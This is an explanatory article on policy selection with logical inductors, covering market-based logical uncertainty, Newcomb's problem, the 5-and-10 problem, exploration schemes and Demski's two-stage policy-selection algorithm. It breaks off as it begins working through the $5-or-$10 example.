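# Policy selection with logical inductors, and how early to commit

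## Logical inductors and updateless choice

Policy selection with logical inductors is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose among its options. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises them as it runs. In late 2017 Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that an agent could run a logical inductor briefly, use the early probabilities to choose a policy, meaning a general rule for how to act, and let that policy decide how to act on the better probabilities the agent computes later. The proposal draws on the mathematics of logical inductors, where the main claims have proofs, and on the theory of updateless choice, in which an agent adopts rules before it receives certain information. Most writing that joins the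 two is in forum posts, which usually only sketch their arguments.

### Uncertainty about a computation

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical from logical uncertainty using the example of an observer who knows exactly which program a computer runs but cannot tell what it will print. If the input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and no amount of thought will reveal how the coin landed. If the program instead computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi, which the observer has not worked out, the uncertainty is logical, and the observer could resolve it with enough thought alone.

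Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be certain of φ. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives φ probability 0. Every provable or refutable statement thus gets probability 1 or 0 at once, an idealisation that philosophers call logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. One remedy is to apply the rule only after someone has proved the implication, but that does not settle what probability φ should have in the meantime.

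Most people would assign a 10% probability to each possible value of a digit that nobody has computed, since there are ten digits and no apparent reason to favour any of them. A logical inductor reaches the same answer using a market.

### Shares, traders and the no-exploitation criterion

The market offers a share in every statement of some formal language. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. At each step n, the algorithm posts a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every share. The price represents a probability, so a price of 10 cents for a share in "this digit is a 7" means a 10% chance that it is. The market state at step n is the full list of prices at that step.

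The market runs alongside a deductive process, a theorem prover that releases a growing set of proved statements. A standard choice is to release, by step n, every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The inductor gets no other information, so in effect it receives only messages like "statement 92305 or statement 19666 is true", with no indication of what the statements are about.

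The traders are programs. At each step, a trader produces a strategy that turns the history of prices, including the current ones, into orders to buy and sell. The time it takes to write its strategy for step n may grow only polynomially in n, which is what "efficient" means in this subject. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because the prices themselves depend on the orders. For a sentence that amounts to "my own price at this step is below 50 cents", a trader that could buy whenever the price is under 50 cents and sell otherwise would leave the market with no stable price. If its orders change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

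At step n, a trader's cash and shares have a value under each assignment of true and false to all statements that agrees, by the rules of "and", "or" and "not", with what the deductive process has released so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all steps and assignments, never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper bound. For example, if the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can exploit it by buying one share at every step. The trader risks only a finite sum before the proof appears, and gains 50 cents a step from then on.

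A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If the deductive process later releases "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment, because each one makes at least one of the two statements true. Such traders use no information about φ or ψ individually and only correct inconsistent prices.

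A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines exploitation as following a strategy that can win an unlimited amount while risking only a finite loss. This condition is weaker than the classical requirement that a rational person's odds admit no Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses that person money however things turn out. Only a logically omniscient person is safe under the classical requirement, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than his customer can win.

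Garrabrant and colleagues proved that computable logical inductors exist, and their construction explains much of the later discussion of wealth inside the market. At step n, the algorithm considers the first n traders in a list of all efficient traders. It runs each one under a range of starting budgets, giving less weight to larger budgets and to traders further down the list. It scales down any order that could cost a trader more than its budget plus its winnings so far. It then adds up the orders and searches for prices at which the combined order can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The combined trader therefore gains less than one dollar over all time. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position and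 its other losses are bounded. So no trader can exploit the market. A trader that has bet well can place larger orders and so move prices further, while one that has used up its budget drops out.

### What the criterion guarantees in the limit

The guarantees concern sequences of statements, with one statement for each step n. Let φ_n be the claim that a certain distant digit of pi is a 7. The digit's position grows so fast with n that computing the digit takes far longer than n steps, though φ_n itself is quick to write down.

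If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, one per step, then the price of the nth theorem at step n tends to 1, however long its proof. The argument uses a trader that buys whenever the price falls below 1 − ε, waits for the theorem to be proved, collects at least ε and starts again. If the price fell that low infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market, which the logical induction criterion rules out. So if a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, the inductor eventually prices "its nth output is 0, 1 or 2" near 1 long before anyone could run the program on input n, even if no general proof of the pattern exists.

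*Frequencies.* The digits of pi follow no pattern of that kind. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true statements is p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can select, even a rule that uses the market's own prices. For such a sequence, the price of φ_n at step n tends to p. If the price stayed below 10% too often, a trader could profit by buying shares that pay 10 cents on average for less than 10 cents each. The theorem is proved, but applying it to distant digits of pi assumes that no efficient rule predicts them. Under that assumption, the price of φ_n is near 10% at step n and moves to 0 or 1 much later, when the computation is done.

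A calibration theorem also covers sequences of decidable statements in general. Among statements that the market prices at about 80%, about 80% are true, provided that this proportion converges. It may not. For example, statements might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with each block entirely true or entirely false depending on its own distant digit. The right price is 50% throughout, yet after a long true block, nearly all the statements priced at 50% so far have turned out true. In such a case, the proportion matches the price only from time to time. Calibration holds without the convergence condition when the outcomes of earlier statements can be computed before the next price is due.

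The market also prices statements about its own prices. Take a sequence of statements such as "the price of φ_n at step n lies between 9% and 11%". The inductor's price for the nth statement at step n tends to 1 where the statement holds by a small margin and to 0 where it fails by a small margin. The margin can shrink to zero as n grows, but it cannot be left out. For a sentence equivalent to "my price at this step is below 80%", the price converges to 80%, and no efficient trader can tell which side of 80% it falls on. These results bear on decisions because an agent's action is also the output of a computation, so the market prices statements about what the agent will do.

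Let g(n) be some step later than n. As n grows, the price of φ_n at step n approaches the market's step-n expectation of its price at step g(n). Conditional on that later price exceeding some level p, the price at step n is at least about p. In the digit of pi example, the market prices φ_n at 10% at step n, and its expectation of the later price is also 10%, though that price will in the end be 0 or 1. Conditional on the later price exceeding 95%, the probability of φ_n at step n is about 95% or more. Garrabrant and colleagues call this self-trust. The result would fail for self-referential sentences if the condition on the later price were a sharp cutoff, so the theorem uses a threshold that switches on gradually.

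All of these results concern limits. "The price tends to 10%" means that for any tolerance there is some step after which the price stays within it, with no bound on how late that step comes. By a theorem in the same paper, a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed at finitely many steps, for example by setting every price at step 23 to zero. Another result is that no computable function gives, for each theorem and each ε, a step after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. Such a function would let us decide whether any statement is provable, which no algorithm can do. We would search at the same time for a proof and for a step later than the function allows at which the price is still too low. One search must succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement stays away from 1 in the limit.

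At step 1,000, the criterion allows the market to price a claim about a distant digit of pi at 0%, 10% or 97%. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". An agent that chooses its policy at an early step also faces a theoretical problem, because the theorems don't guarantee that any particular early price is accurate.

### Conditional contracts and expected utility

Choosing between options requires judging what would follow from each, and an inductor's conditional prices provide that judgement. The price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. It is the price of a bet on φ that counts only if ψ is true. For example, if ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 40, the conditional price is 80 cents. A trader can make this bet at no upfront cost by buying one share of "φ and ψ" and selling 0.8 shares of ψ. If ψ is false, both are worthless and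 the trader gains and loses nothing. If ψ is true, the trader gains 20 cents when φ is also true and loses 80 cents when it is not.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that conditioning every market state on ψ in this way yields another logical inductor, now for the original axioms plus ψ. This result, too, is reassuring only about the long run. An early market whose prices do not yet follow the rules for "and" might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent. The conditional probability would then be 1,200%, so the definition caps it at 100%.

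The market's prices also give expected values. If the agent's utility U, a number that measures how well things go for it, is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its expected value E_n(U) is the average of the n prices that the market gives to "U > 0", "U > 1/n", "U > 2/n", up to "U > (n − 1)/n". Averaging the conditional prices given "the agent takes action a" instead gives the conditional expected utility of a. The simplest agent one can build on an inductor, here called the one-stage agent, runs the market to step n and takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility. This method fails if the agent is already sure that it will not take some action. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, that the calculation then divides zero by zero.

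### Newcomb's problem

Conditional expected utility treats an action as evidence about everything correlated with it. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969, raises the question of whether it should. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses.

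| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the forecast is right with probability q whichever option the agent takes, taking only the opaque box has a conditional expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has one of (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box is better when q exceeds 0.5005, so even a mediocre predictor is enough. The argument for taking both is that the money is already in place, the choice cannot change it, and both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whether or not the opaque box is empty. Philosophers who hold that only the causal effects of an act should count accept this argument. An agent that maximises conditional expected utility takes one box, so long as its probabilities reflect the predictor's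 record.

### Acts and policies

That agent also fails in a variant of the puzzle where both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts the million in the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An agent that first updates on what it sees and then compares actions will, if it sees the million, calculate that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the large box yields $1,000,000, so it takes both. A reliable predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. An agent that decides beforehand to take only the large box if it sees the million, and keeps to that rule, gets the million.

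A policy π fixes an action for each possible observation o. Before the observation, the expected utility of π is the sum over all o of P(o given π) × E(U given o and π). If the probability of each observation does not depend on the policy, and the payoff after o depends only on what the policy prescribes for o, then one can maximise each term separately, and the best policy consists of the acts that an updating agent would choose anyway. Most everyday decisions meet these conditions. The predictor violates the first condition, because the probability of seeing a full box is close to 1 under one policy and close to 0 under the other.

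Under Wei Dai's 2009 updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best from before the observation and then acts on it. Critics can reply that a person who sees the million has no reason left to forgo $1,000, and that a policy worth adopting in advance may not be worth following now. Defenders answer that an updating agent who saw the puzzle coming would want to bind itself or replace its decision procedure. The updateless agent is meant to be reflectively consistent, which means it would have no such wish.

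An ideal Bayesian agent, which starts from a prior probability distribution and conditions it on whatever it observes, can carry out Dai's instruction at any time as long as it stores the prior. The prior is uncertain only about which world is actual. Ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience, so the prior already includes the payoff of every policy in every possible world. An agent that returns to the prior therefore sets aside its observations but can still evaluate policies just as well.

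Now suppose the information is a distant digit of pi that the agent has computed. To be logically updateless, the agent would have to choose its policy from a prior that lacks the digit. Demski and Garrabrant list this among the open problems of decision theory, because Dai's theory is thoroughly Bayesian and the handling of logical uncertainty is much less so. Between step 1 and step n, a logical inductor admits more traders, shifts wealth among them and starts to price statements it previously ignored, so its market state at step n is not the state at step 1 conditioned on a list of theorems. In the construction of Garrabrant and colleagues, the first market state reflects only one trader and gives a price of zero to every statement outside that trader's orders, so a prior like that lacks arithmetic as well as the digit.

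The remaining option, which Demski's proposal takes, is to pick an intermediate step and treat its market state as a prior. At a very early step, the market's prices still leave the digit uncertain, but the prices that compare policies may be useless. As the market runs longer, those prices improve, but so do its estimates of pi's digits, and at some step the deductive process outputs the digit itself.

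## Why an agent that predicts itself has to explore

An agent that ranks policies with an early market relies on conditional prices, which can mislead it even when it chooses between two sums of money. Scott Garrabrant, who introduced logical inductors with his coauthors, explained how in a 2017 forum post, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. His example concerns the one-stage agent, and he sketches his arguments without proving them in full.

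### The 5-and-10 problem

At each step n, the agent can take $5 or $10. Let A_n be the number of dollars it takes. Its utility is U_n = A_n/10, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. The agent follows this rule:

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n given A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n given A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise.

This problem has no predictor and no hidden information. Garrabrant described a logical inductor with which the agent eventually takes the $5 at every step, so we can't prove for every logical inductor that the agent takes the $10 at all sufficiently late steps. He starts from the standard construction and gives a single trader most of the wealth. Each step then goes as follows.

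1. The wealthy trader places conditional bets until the market expects a utility of about 0.5 given that the agent takes the $5, and about 0 given that it takes the $10. Other traders may disagree, but they don't have enough money to move these prices much.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5.
3. The deductive process works out that A_n = 5 and U_n = 0.5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, so it loses nothing on them.
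4. The trader's bets about the $10 are void, because the agent did not take the $10.
5. The trader has as much money as before and repeats the trick at step n + 1.

This assumes that the deductive process works out A_n and U_n before the next step begins. If it takes longer, the trader can do the same thing on a sparser sequence of steps.

Traders with accurate beliefs about the $10 can't correct the price. Suppose the wealthy trader has pushed the conditional price of "U_n = 1" given "A_n = 10" down to 1 cent. Another trader can bet against this price by buying one share of "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" and selling 0.01 shares of "A_n = 10". This bet would gain 99 cents if the agent took the $10. But the agent takes the $5, so both kinds of share are worthless, and the trader gains nothing even if it makes the bet at every step.

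The market still satisfies the logical induction criterion, but the criterion constrains prices much more tightly than ratios of tiny prices. Since the agent always takes the $5, the prices of "A_n = 10" and "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" both correctly tend to 0. If these prices are 0.1 cents and 0.001 cents, both are almost exactly right, yet dividing the second by the first gives a conditional probability of 1%. There is a theorem that conditioning a logical inductor on a statement yields another logical inductor, but it doesn't help here because "A_n = 10" is false and is a different statement at every step.

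Garrabrant gave a similar example in a short talk, *What Would I Do* (2020). An agent that goes left always wins, and one that goes right wins half the time. The market may keep pricing a win at about one half given that the agent goes right and about zero given that it goes left. The agent then always goes right and gets no evidence about going left. David Manheim, who was in the audience, compared this to a robot in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* that never crosses an empty street because it has never found out what happens when it does.

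It is unclear how often a market would go wrong in this way without a trader designed to cause it. William_S asked in a comment on Garrabrant's post whether the wealthy trader was representative of the difficulty. Sam Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often use something like worst-case analysis instead. He expected the problems they find that way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question.

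### When the payoffs can be proved

Agents that act on proofs can fail in the same way. Such an agent might prove that it gets nothing if it takes the $10, and so take the $5. The proof is sound, because "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is trivially true of an agent that does not take the $10. Researchers call these statements spurious counterfactuals. A common remedy is the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take.

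The commenter cousin_it pointed out that idealised agents don't need this rule if they have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops. He concluded that the problem might lie in the approximation rather than the ideal. Eisenstat agreed that provability methods can handle the plain 5-and-10 problem, and said they fit naturally with logical induction. He suggested making the inductor's prices respect the rules of "and", "or" and "not" at every step, and giving proved statements a price of exactly 1. The statement "if A_n = 10 then U_n = 1" has a very short proof. Once its price is exactly 1, the price of "A_n = 10 and U_n is not 1" is exactly 0. The conditional probability of U_n = 1 given A_n = 10 is then 1 as long as "A_n = 10" has a positive price, and no amount of money can change it.

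Eisenstat regarded the plain problem as an illustration. The problem is harder when the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action yields and must generalise from earlier results. Suppose the second option's reward depends on the output of a program that takes far longer than n steps to run. The agent can then judge that option only by how similar options turned out, and it has no such results if it has never taken one. Eisenstat thought this kind of problem would need new ideas.

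### Taking each action now and then

Garrabrant considered a fix called epsilon exploration, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability ε. His version puts two clauses in front of the original rule:

- A_n = 5 if P_n(A_n = 5) < ε.
- A_n = 10 if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε.
- Otherwise, the agent compares the conditional expected utilities as before.

The agent can explore without a source of random numbers. Suppose ε is 1% and the agent has settled on the $5. The market learns this, and the price of "A_n = 10" falls. As soon as it drops below 1%, the second clause makes the agent take the $10. So "A_n = 10" is now equivalent to "the price of this statement is below 1%", and the price of such a self-referential statement converges to the threshold. The agent therefore takes the $10 about 1% of the time, at steps the market can't predict.

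In *What Would I Do*, Garrabrant presented this as a general way for a program to produce pseudo-randomness, by predicting its own output and then doing the opposite. An agent that goes left whenever it gives "left" a probability below one half, and right otherwise, becomes unpredictable in the limit. If the probability of "left" were clearly above one half infinitely often, a trader could bet on "right" at those steps and win every time. But the agent's choices need not look like independent coin flips. The proportion of times it goes left comes arbitrarily close to one half again and again, but it may drift away in between, with long runs of the same choice.

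Exploration bankrupts the wealthy trader. When the agent takes the $10, the bets about the $10 count, and the trader loses 99 cents on every contract it sold for a cent. This happens infinitely often, so its money runs out, and the traders that bet against it gain. The wealthy trader could try to prevent exploration by holding the price of "A_n = 10" just above 1%, but it would then have to keep paying more than a cent each for shares that turn out to be worthless, which would also bankrupt it. Once the trader is bankrupt, the conditional prices reflect what the $10 is worth, and the agent takes it except when it explores. More exactly, Garrabrant claimed that the lower density of the steps at which the agent takes the $5 is at most ε, meaning that the proportion of such steps keeps returning to about ε or less, though it may rise in between.

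William_S asked whether new traders could replace exploration by betting that every action has at least probability ε. Eisenstat replied that the wealthy trader would still keep its money, because a conditional bet is void unless its condition comes true. The agent must sometimes take the action for that trader to lose money.

### What exploration costs

With ε fixed at 1%, an agent that has learned the right answer still takes the $5 about once in a hundred steps and earns about $9.95 on average, however long it runs. This loss is small, but if one option were disastrous, an agent that made many decisions would eventually take it.

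*Density Zero Exploration* (2017), a post that credits the idea to Garrabrant, explains how an agent can make its average loss vanish by letting its exploration rate shrink, though not too fast. If the agent explores with probability 2^(−n) at step n, the expected total number of explorations is at most 1, and a rich enough trader can survive them. A rate of 1/n can also fail, even though 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, because the trader can bet only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the exploration rates add up to only 1. The agent might then go wrong forever at those steps, which could be the ones that matter most.

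The post solves this by having the agent explore enough on every infinite set of steps that an efficient trader could single out. Each such set X gets a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. At the kth member of X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. Within any one set these probabilities add up to infinity, so no efficient trader can discourage a good action throughout the set without going broke. The probability of exploring at step n, summed over all sets, still tends to 0.

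A later post, *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018), raised a problem with delayed feedback. The obvious proof that the agent explores infinitely often uses a trader that sells shares in "the agent will explore at this step" and would make unlimited profits if the agent stopped exploring. If news of whether the agent explored arrives very late, that trader either runs up unlimited debts while it waits or trades too rarely to profit from the shrinking exploration rate. The author later added that this is not really an issue as long as feedback arrives promptly enough on some subsequence of the steps in question.

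Reducing the exploration rate over time does not solve the problem of actions with lasting consequences. An agent should never take an action that would permanently destroy everything of value, but exploration requires it to do so at some point. After Garrabrant's 2020 talk, Ben Pace asked whether it was awful to need an exploration rule just to have accurate beliefs. Garrabrant agreed that it was, but said it felt like the best available way to deal with spurious counterfactuals.

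In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) require that an agent not overestimate its own rewards on average in the long run. The agent must also keep testing any efficiently computable hypothesis that keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, and may reject it only if the results fall further and further short of its predictions. The theory does not require random exploration.

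### When the prediction itself pays

Exploration has a further problem that a better schedule can't solve. Garrabrant changed the utility function to

U_n = (A_n + 100 · P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000

and kept the agent with exploration. The division by 1,000 only keeps utilities between 0 and 1. In dollars, the agent receives what it takes plus a bonus of up to $100, in proportion to the market's probability that it takes the $5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor is the agent's own market and so knows no more than the agent does.

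With ε at 1%, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Agent takes the $5 | Agent takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Market gives "A_n = 5" a price of 99% | $104 | $109 |
| Market gives "A_n = 5" a price of 1% | $6 | $11 |

An agent that nearly always took the $5 would get $104 at most steps. But when it explored and took the $10, it would get $109, because the market had not predicted the exploration and the bonus was still $99. The market would learn to expect $5 more when the agent takes the $10, and the agent would start taking the $10. The price of "A_n = 5" and the bonus would then fall until the agent was getting $11 at most steps. Exploring the $5 would now yield only $6, confirming that the $10 is better. So the agent settles on the $10 and gets $93 less per step than if it had reliably taken the $5.

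The market's beliefs are accurate throughout. At step n, the agent can look up P_n(A_n = 5), which is the same whichever action it then takes. Whatever that number is, taking the $10 pays $5 more than taking the $5. But an agent that could bind itself in advance to take the $5 would do so, so the one-stage agent is not reflectively consistent. Someone who counts only causal effects would still say that the agent chooses correctly each time, and that the market happens to reward a disposition the agent lacks.

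A stronger predictor would remove the difficulty. If it could predict when the agent was about to explore, the agent would get $105 for an exploratory $5, including the full bonus, and only $10 for an exploratory $10. The agent could then learn from exploration that taking the $5 earns more. With a predictor no stronger than the agent, exploration breaks the link between action and prediction. Garrabrant expected the same effect to make such an agent defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

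Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) points out that exploration teaches an agent what happens when it acts unpredictably, but in Newcomb's problem and many games the agent needs to know what happens when it acts predictably. The direct remedy is to explore on a schedule that others can predict, but if the agent's own market can predict it too, the price of every action the agent won't take goes to 0. The conditional prices then become unreliable again, as in the 5-and-10 problem. The agent needs exploration that its own market can't predict when the agent chooses but that a predictor with more time can. To get both, Demski proposed choosing with an earlier market state and exploring over policies instead of single actions.

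## How the early market picks a policy

### From trying actions to trying policies

Demski reached the full proposal in two posts. In *Predictable Exploration*, from October 2017, he first considered an agent that faces the decision problem of step n but decides with the prices from step n − 1, n/2 or log n. The agent's exploration still can't be predicted from those earlier prices, so its conditional prices stay meaningful, but another agent that runs the same inductor for n steps can predict it. On its own, this change only makes the agent less intelligent, because it ignores better prices that it could have computed.

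He therefore combined it with exploration over policies. An agent that predictably tries single actions finds out what happens when it reliably does one thing, which is little help in a game where the best play is to randomise or to respond to what the other player will probably do. If the agent tries whole policies, the early market can learn the value of a rule such as "cooperate if the late price of the other player cooperating is above 90%".

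The agent then decides in two stages, first on a policy and later on an action. In reply to a comment, Demski gave a reason for deciding early, which is that an agent can choose at an early step to put the decision off but can't choose at a late step to have decided sooner. For example, at the early step the agent can pick the policy "do what the one-stage agent would do at step n".

The October post left the definition of a policy vague. In principle, a policy is any function from late market states to actions, and there are far too many of these to compare. Suppose the late market covered only 20 statements, and the agent only checked whether each price was above 50%. There would be 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible results, and if the agent had two actions to choose from for each result, there would be 2^1,048,576 policies. Demski expected policies based on a few key beliefs to bring most of the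 benefit, but he had no rule for choosing those beliefs.

### The algorithm

In Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (1 December 2017), policies are programs, and the agent has a limited list of them, Π_n, which grows with n. Each step n has its own decision problem with utility U(n), and the agent cares only about U(n) when it faces that problem. The commitment time f(n) can be any slowly growing function of n, such as log n. The agent works as follows.

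- m = f(n).
- best_n = the policy p in Π_n with the highest E_m(U(x) given f(x) = m and policy(x) = p).
- policy_n = a random member of Π_n if exploration_n is true, and best_n otherwise.
- A(n) = policy_n(P_n).

The first line fixes the early step. In the second, the agent uses the early prices to estimate the utility of each policy, conditional on following it, and finds the policy with the highest estimate. The third occasionally replaces that policy with a random one. The fourth runs the chosen policy on the late market state to get the agent's action. Demski sketched the arguments for the construction and described what the agent would do in the limit, but the post contains no theorems.

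For example, let f(n) be log2 n, rounded down, and let n be 1,000,000. Since 2^19 = 524,288 and 2^20 = 1,048,576, m is 19. The agent runs the inductor for 19 steps. For each policy on its list, it averages 19 conditional prices, for the statements "U(x) > 0", "U(x) > 1/19" and so on up to "U(x) > 18/19". It picks the policy with the highest average, unless it explores. It then runs the inductor for another 999,981 steps and gives the policy the prices from step 1,000,000.

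Every n from 524,288 to 1,048,575 gives the same m. If the list of policies doesn't change within that range, best_n is the same policy for all 524,288 problems. The agent can still act differently from one problem to the next, because the policy receives different late prices each time.

### Why the early market prices an unknown problem

The second line estimates U(x) for an unknown x instead of U(n) because a trader can only bet on a statement it has time to write down, and n may be too long. With f(n) = log2 n, this is not a problem, because 1,000,000 has only 20 binary digits. But if f(n) were log2(log2 n), rounded down, any n with m = 19 would have more than half a million binary digits, and at step 19 the market might not trade any statement that mentions n. A statement about "some x with f(x) = 19" stays short however slowly f grows, because 19 has only five binary digits.

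For simplicity, Demski also assumed that the inductor withstands exponential-time traders, whose running time at step m can grow like 2^(m^k) for any fixed k. An ordinary logical inductor only has to withstand polynomial-time traders. From the stronger assumption he concluded that the early market must eventually have good beliefs about statements whose length is a fixed multiple of the length of m, which is long enough to include m, a description of the problem and a short policy. Polynomial-time traders can also write statements of that length, so the stronger assumption mainly adds a margin of safety to the argument.

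Inductors of this kind exist. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* gives a short proof sketch that the market states of an ordinary inductor at steps 2^(2^1), 2^(2^2), 2^(2^3) and so on form an exponential-time inductor. Suppose an exponential-time trader could exploit this thinned-out market. A polynomial-time trader could then copy it by trading only at steps 2^(2^k) of the ordinary market, where it places the other trader's orders. At those steps it can use a number of operations polynomial in 2^(2^k), far more than the copied trader needs. It would therefore exploit the ordinary market, which is impossible.

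Under this assumption, the early market can correctly price facts that the agent is meant to be undecided about, even though m is small. In an inductor built this way, step 19 is step 2^524,288 of the ordinary inductor. With f(n) = log2 n, a trader that takes 2^m operations takes roughly n of them, and the assumption allows it any fixed power of n. So in the limit, the early market correctly prices any fact about problem n that a program can compute in time polynomial in n. The agent can be undecided about a digit of pi at the early step only if the digit is harder to compute than that or f grows more slowly than log2 n.

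Demski thinks pricing an unknown x should do little harm, because the policy can take account of the true n later. Suppose the agent should go left if n has a certain property and right if it doesn't. The policy "go left if the late price of the property is above 50%" does well on every problem in the range. The early market's prices can reflect this without identifying which problem the agent faces.

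The post doesn't explain how the market should spread its probability over the possible values of x. If the only axiom about x is f(x) = m, a theorem can settle a bet on "U(x) > 1/2" only when the answer is the same for every x in the range, so traders would get no feedback about averages. A full construction would have to define x, perhaps as one problem in the range that the early market can't pick out in advance.

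### Exploration that becomes predictable after step m

The early market must be unable to predict exploration, or the agent would again be dividing one tiny price by another. Demski ensures this by diagonalising against the early market, defining exploration_n in terms of the market's own prediction of it. For example, exploration_n can be the statement "the price of this statement at step f(n) is below 1%". As with the one-stage agent's exploration, the market can't predict at that step whether the statement is true. Similar statements can determine which policy the agent draws.

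Anyone who has run the inductor for m steps can compare the price with 1% and work out best_n, which depends only on the early prices and the list. A predictor with more than m steps therefore knows which policy the agent will follow, even when the agent is exploring. When the agent tries a policy, such a predictor responds to that policy, and the early market learns the result. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor was the agent's own market, the agent learned from exploration only what happened when it acted unpredictably.

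The learning is extremely slow. If n is too long for the early market to write, the agent can have only one exploration statement for each value of m. By problem 1,048,575, m has taken 20 values, from 0 to 19. With exploration at 1%, the expected number of explorations is 0.2. That number reaches one only after about 100 values of m, when n is around 2^100, or 10^30. Demski acknowledged that f slows convergence, and his claims concern only the limit.

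The results also arrive late. If a policy reads the late prices, the deductive process can't determine the policy's action until it has computed the market state at step n, which is at least 2^m steps after the start when f(n) = log2 n. If the exploration rate shrinks, the agent therefore has the problem of delayed news described in *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration*. If the rate stays fixed, a trader with accurate beliefs can wait, since the same mistake will keep recurring and exploration will keep testing it.

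### How fast the list of policies can grow

The list has to grow so that it eventually includes the best policy. But if it grows too fast, the agent may keep choosing policies whose values the market has overestimated.

Suppose every policy is worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently of the others. With one policy, the estimate averages 0.5. With two, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the higher of the two averages 0.55. With ten, all the estimates are too low only once in 1,024 times, so the highest averages almost 0.6. Each estimate is still right on average, but the estimate of the chosen policy is nearly always too high. If the agent keeps adding policies that the market has not yet learned to price, the chosen policy's estimate can stay too high forever, even though the estimate for each policy eventually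 becomes accurate.

Demski argued that a trader can prevent this if the list grows slowly enough. Let δ be the average amount by which the market overestimates the chosen policy. The trader can't tell exactly which policy will have the highest estimate, because its orders must vary continuously with prices, and a tiny change in price can change which policy is highest. But it can bet that the estimate is too high for every policy within τ of the highest, for some τ smaller than δ. The bets are conditional, so only the one on the policy that the agent follows counts. The trader sells that bet for at least the highest estimate minus τ, and the bet pays out the highest estimate minus δ on average, so the trader gains at least δ − τ on average. If the overestimate never shrank, the trader could repeat this without limit, which the logical induction criterion rules out. The trader can then lower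 τ as n grows, so the overestimate has to shrink towards zero.

This works only if the trader has time to go through the whole list at the early step. Demski did not calculate which growth rates allow this. He thought it "quite likely" that some rate works, and said that finding one would require going through the formal definition of trading strategies and their running times. This step is therefore a conjecture with a plausible argument behind it.

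Exploration also limits how fast the list can grow. *Density Zero Exploration* shows that a wealthy trader can stop the agent from using a good action unless the chances of trying it add up to infinity, and the same holds for policies. Suppose the list doubles with every problem, and the agent explores 1% of the time by picking uniformly from the list. The chance of trying a given policy is 0.5% on the first problem, 0.25% on the second and so on. These chances add up to 1%, so the agent will probably never try that policy. If the list grows by one policy per problem, the chances fall like 1/n and their sum is infinite. Even then, as with single actions, a trader could survive by betting only on a sparse set of problems, so the list must grow more slowly still, or the agent must give some policies more than an equal share of the exploration.

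### The $5 or $10 choice

Demski first tested the construction on the choice between $5 and $10, where the one-stage agent can take the $5 forever. He claimed that the new agent converges to taking the $10. His brief explanation can be spelled out with three policies. "Five" always takes the $5, "ten" always takes the $10, and "compare" acts as the one-stage agent would.

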